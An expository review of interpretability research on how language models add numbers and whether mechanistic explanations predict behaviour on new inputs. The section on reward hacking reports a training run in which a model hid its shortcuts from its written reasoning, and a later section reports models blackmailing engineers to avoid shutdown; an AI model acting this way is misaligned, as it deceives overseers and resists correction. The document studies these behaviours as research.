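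To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with one calculated from the helix for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, so the helix captured about 86 per cent of the effect. A standard statistical summary with as many dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the helix did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that the models also represent something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

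Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the answer, a + b, at the last position in the prompt. They regard this as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm, but it is weaker than that. The helix shows how the models represent the answer, and several procedures could produce it. The pizza algorithm, for example, also ends with a point at the angle of a + b. Establishing that the models use the clock algorithm would require showing how the layers in between combine the two angles. The researchers trace this in GPT-J, where they propose that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position, units in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later layers read off the answer.

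In a third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The group traced these paths in a substitute model that is easier to interpret but only approximates Haiku, and a trace of one sum can't show how often Haiku works this way.

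The three accounts can't be ranked by their percentages, because the figures measure different things. The 96 per cent is the performance of a circuit whose units the researchers then had to interpret, the 86 per cent is the effect of one representation of one input, and the Anthropic trace has no comparable figure. Nearly all the tests used sums that the models get right, although GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

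The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to answers ending in 8 is active on one part of the circle that repeats every 10, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is active on one part of the line. The bag of heuristics could therefore describe single units, while the helix describes what many units represent together. Anthropic's two paths also resemble two types of heuristic, one for the last digit and one for the range.

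Researchers still disagree about whether the units form an organised procedure or a collection of rules that happen to cover most sums. Rotating the answer's position on the last-digit circle by 36° could help settle this. The rotation should raise the last digit by one on every sum if the model relies on that circle, but only on some sums if the model uses a loose collection of rules. All the models in these studies are at least two years old, and newer ones may add differently.

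### The model's own explanation

Lindsey's group also asked Claude how it had worked out 36 + 59. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is how children learn to add at school, but the trace showed no such steps.

The explanation is a behavioural model of Claude. It predicts that Claude will answer 95, as well as every other correct sum, so it works well as an as-if model. Claude produced the explanation itself, but that is little evidence that it is also right as a process model. Claude learned to explain addition from text by people who carry the one, and it doesn't need access to how its own layers calculate to predict such text well.

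An experiment could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a researcher replaced Claude's information about the last digits with that from 31 + 52, whose last digits add up to 3 with nothing to carry. Claude would answer 83 if it carries, because it would add 3 tens and 5 tens, but 93 if it combines the last digit with an approximate total of 92.

The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce the answer. But when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer can depend on that reasoning. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then uses that 1, the written carry is part of how it gets the answer, and changing the digit should change the result. The model may still leave out things that affect its answer, and training can make this more common.

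During training, a model may learn to take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

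Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google knew otherwise only because it also examined the solutions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

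## Does knowing the mechanism help to predict behaviour in new situations?

Milton Friedman wanted economists to judge a theory by its predictions, and researchers can judge explanations of neural networks the same way. A correct explanation should be most useful where a model fitted to past behaviour has no data, such as when a central bank changes its policy or a ball flies under altered gravity. Only a few experiments have tested this directly. In some of them, information from inside a network predicted its behaviour on new inputs better than information from outside it did. But explanations that closely matched a network on familiar inputs have failed on new ones, and some good internal predictors did not cause the behaviour they predicted.

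### Good predictions of orbits, bad predictions of forces

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted orbits very accurately, but nobody could use them to work out how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Newton's law of gravity accounts for the ellipses and also gives the force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

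Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it, continuing its training with a small amount of data, to predict the force on a planet at each moment.

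The model predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly. To find out what law its predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but one of the five formulas made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

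A much simpler method, which was given the true masses and distances and predicted each force from the two most similar cases, recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The comparison favours this method, because the transformer had to infer everything from the orbits, and a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by including two forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, with the force falling by a factor of 2.7 for each extra unit of distance.

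### Testing how a network generalises

One failed task might be a fluke, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others when a few examples leave many rules possible. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a world model, which is an account of the facts that matter in each situation. Those facts are the situation's state.
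2. Make up many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

Suppose the inputs are movements along a line of five squares, starting from the first. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, while "right, right, stay" ends on the third. Each dataset labels every square 0 or 1 at random. If the network generalises by position, every copy will give the first two sequences the same label, but only about half the copies will give the first and third the same label.

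The researchers turned these comparisons into two scores, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. On the five squares, a transformer always predicted legal moves, but it scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. The orbit network also did poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and it made different predictions for orbits in nearly identical states.

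A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game made the network worse at telling boards apart. The likely reason is that it grouped together different boards with the same legal moves, since its predictions for such boards were more alike.

This result need not conflict with the evidence that an Othello network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. A network can represent the board and still not rely on that representation to generalise when it learns an arbitrary new rule from 100 examples. The same training raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, so it must have produced something useful about the board.

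The main objection to the method is that a network might calculate forces while predicting orbits, yet learn the new task in some other way. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result depends on how the network learns as well as on what it computed before. Vafa and colleagues accept that they are testing how a model learns, not what its fixed representations contain.

How much this matters depends on what fine-tuning does, which researchers understand poorly. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that it may only add a thin "wrapper" around representations the network already has. If so, the orbit network's failure to produce forces is fairly good evidence that it had no convenient representation of force. If fine-tuning changes more than that, the evidence is weaker.

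### One network like Kepler, another like Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) avoided the objection by examining the orbit network before fine-tuning. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the network learn a separate vector for each one. At the start of training, nothing in these vectors indicated that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, a linear probe recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86, and the recovered points of a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. Calculating 1/r² requires accurate distances, so this supports the conclusion that the network did not use Newton's law. However, a linear probe could miss positions that the network stored nonlinearly.

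Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers that received the coordinates directly. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet's acceleration depends on its current position, so its last two positions are enough to predict the next one. The researchers limited some networks to the last two positions and let others use a hundred, then probed both kinds for forces and for the dimensions of the elliptical orbit.

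| Positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the first kind of network is Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks. Anyone with two positions and an accurate prediction of the third can calculate the acceleration by addition and subtraction, and in these simulations force is proportional to acceleration. A probe for force would therefore probably succeed on any network that predicted well from two positions. The probes also can't show that either network uses the information they detect.

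The networks given a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in radically unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. One could test it by having a collision knock a planet onto a new orbit, much as the experimenters changed a ball's path in mid-flight. A network that relied on the last two positions should soon predict the new orbit correctly, while one that fitted an ellipse to the last hundred would mix positions from the old and new orbits.

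### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing part of a mechanism helps to predict a language model's mistakes. It used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) and five tasks for which earlier work had identified at least part of the mechanism.

In one task, the model must decide whether a price lies within a range. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit, checks whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true. The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate intermediate values, such as the results of these checks, in the model's activations. They then used a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly.

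Suppose the new question is whether $7 lies between $5 and $9. The researchers take the activation that should record "above the lower limit" and insert it into a run on a question the model has already answered correctly, such as whether $2 lies between $4 and $8. The answer there is "no", because $2 is too low. If the inserted activation does record "above the lower limit", the answer should change to "yes". The researchers repeat this with several old questions. The more often the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the more likely they think it is that the model answered the new question correctly.

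They compared this method with two others. One used the probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no knowledge of the model's internal states. The other was a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt, whatever role those activations played. They fitted the methods on ordinary questions and tested them on altered ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the scores for the best version of each method on five of the ten alterations.

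| Alteration | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a name: names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions: new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam: distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction: longer text | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

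Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, with scores 13.84 per cent higher on average than those of earlier methods. On the price task, the probe scored higher on ordinary questions, with 0.96 against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. One would expect this if the probe had relied partly on features that correlate with correct answers only in familiar questions.

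The advantage was small on the exam questions, where Huang and colleagues knew little about how the model reaches its answers. Those questions range from law to algebra and have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format. The advantage also depended on the details of the method. A version that used only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.62 on the altered price questions, no better than the model's own confidence.

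For the price and name tasks, anyone who knows the algorithm can work out the right answer and compare it with the model's, so those results are more useful for testing the explanation than for catching errors. They are good evidence that the intermediate values the researchers found are still involved when the questions change.

### Predicting which rule a network has learned

If several networks behave identically on all familiar inputs, their behaviour on those inputs can't indicate how they will differ on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into two classes. In training, every string in the first class had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like (()). Strings in the second class had neither property.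 A network could therefore get every training example right by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as they would if they were counting brackets, and others rejected most of them.

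The researchers tried to predict this from the networks' attention on familiar strings. In `())(`, the third bracket is where closing brackets first outnumber opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule. Some attention heads consistently distinguished such positions from others. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But this method identified only 68 per cent of the networks that followed the rule.

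The obvious alternative was to predict from the training settings, such as the number of layers, because these strongly affected which rule a network learned. The scores in the table mean the same as before, with 0.5 as chance.

| Basis of the prediction | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a head that tracks the nesting rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
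| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Someone who already had data on networks with the same settings would have predicted better by ignoring the networks' internal states. With unfamiliar settings, the old data were almost useless, but attention still gave some guidance. By Milton Friedman's standard, the better method therefore differs between the two columns. The second column covers only six combinations of settings, so its exact figures are uncertain.

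Success in that column doesn't mean that the researchers had found the mechanism. When they forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, networks with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but networks with the other type followed it more. The presence of this second type predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves made it follow the rule less.

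The group found a similar separation in 79 small language models trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses sentence structure produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Attention heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted the correct form with a score of 0.76, but interfering with them made almost no difference.

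Li and colleagues accept this consequence and defend the instrumentalist aim of predicting behaviour whether or not the predictor describes a cause. Huang's group, by contrast, found that causal features were more reliable. But Huang's group predicted which inputs one model would get wrong, while Li's group predicted how whole networks would differ. A side effect of learning a rule may show which networks have learned it without showing when one of them will fail.

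In the bracket networks, an intervention's effect on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Forcing equal attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

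### Simplifications that stop matching the network

People usually understand a network through a simplified version of it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such versions still match the original network on new data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The trained networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate at greater depths.

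One simplification reduced each list of numbers that determines attention to four numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. The simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar arrangements but often differed on new ones, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Another simplification made each position attend only to its highest-scoring earlier position. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better at greater depths, so it would have led people to overestimate the original there.

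To see how the first kind of failure can arise, suppose a network outputs x + y, and y is close to zero in all the familiar data. A summary that keeps only x will seem almost perfect until an input has a large y. In the bracket networks, the summaries seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the networks needed for new strings. A tested circuit can have the same weakness. One XOR circuit coped well with slight noise but did worse than its rival on distant inputs.

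Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks trained to continue Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The problem was worst when the networks had to predict words that had appeared earlier in the code. When the researchers simplified one attention head that seemed to copy such words, the network made the same predictions as before 75 per cent of the time in Java but as little as 61 per cent in the unfamiliar languages. There was no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change in the data shows what a simplification has lost.

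Like a behavioural model, a simplified mechanism can therefore fail because researchers fitted it to a limited set of situations. Including some of the new inputs when simplifying the mechanism might help, but only if researchers know in advance what kinds of input to expect.

### A better score on the test but not elsewhere

Training can also stop a test from predicting the behaviour it is meant to predict. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

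Training directly on cases like the test improved the models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced their own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

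The direct training changed what a good score indicated. Lucas's critique describes much the same problem, in which a relation that held under one policy fails under another. But Kutasov and colleagues found the failure with a wider range of behavioural tests, so the result doesn't show that finding it required looking inside the models. It also doesn't show what the more successful training changed. Their paper's title suggests that the models learned reasons, but something else could have made them behave well in more situations, and telling these explanations apart would take evidence about the models' internal states.

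### What a purely predictive model is good for

A model that predicts behaviour without describing its mechanism can still help people to find the mechanism, by showing how much there is to explain. People are inconsistent, so psychologists can't expect a theory to predict every choice in an experiment. They call the best achievable accuracy the noise ceiling. If a theory correctly predicts 65 per cent of choices and a large network reaches 72 per cent on the same data, the theory is missing a pattern that the network captures. If both reach 72 per cent, the theory may have little left to explain.

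Predictive models have already been useful for studying how people choose between lotteries, a question that divided economists. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 risky choice problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

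Oh and Gobet extended the approach to 160 psychological experiments with 10.7 million recorded choices, fine-tuning 14 language models to predict what a participant would choose next. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reports that Centaur, an earlier model of this kind with 70 billion weights, sometimes predicts accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. To test their own models for this, Oh and Gobet replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they had received with placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models had not relied on past choices alone.

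The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely performed almost equally well on new participants in familiar experiments. The typical probability a model gave to a participant's actual choice ranged from about 58 to 60 per cent, as if all eight had reached the same ceiling. On 18 new experiments, that probability ranged from about 36 to 45 per cent, and larger models did clearly better. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such models to estimate the ceiling only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. Even there, the true ceiling may be higher than the estimate, because a different method might find patterns that all these models missed.

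They don't regard their models as theories of thinking, because the models don't describe how a person arrives at a choice. Serre and Pavlick make a similar point about using such models to study the brain. Unless researchers work out what a successful network is doing, they may only replace one system they don't understand with another.

### Should researchers still aim at a complete explanation?

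Fully explaining neural networks is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explained that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, and that the team would now focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it easier to translate a model's activations into ordinary text. Tools that do this already help monitor Anthropic's deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

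Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello and clock networks, had described a similar change in his team in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses tasks that stand in for larger safety problems and give measurable results on current models. Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic approach and the aim of complete understanding as two of six directions in the field.

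The experiments on prediction give the pragmatic approach some support. Huang's group predicted errors from a few intermediate values, and Li's group made useful forecasts with heads that did not implement the rule. Neither group needed a complete account of a network. Such an account might also be too long for anyone to use, and waiting for one would leave current models with fewer safeguards.

The case for continuing is that nobody can tell from a partial explanation whether the part left out will matter later. Translating activations into text simplifies them, and the text could describe a model well in familiar situations but mislead in unfamiliar ones, as the four-number summaries did. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A short time limit also favours tools that work on today's models, and later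 models may be organised differently.

An explanation limited to the parts of a network that matter for familiar behaviour can miss a rule that the network uses on new inputs. Eighteen of the one-layer bracket networks classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the second class wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.
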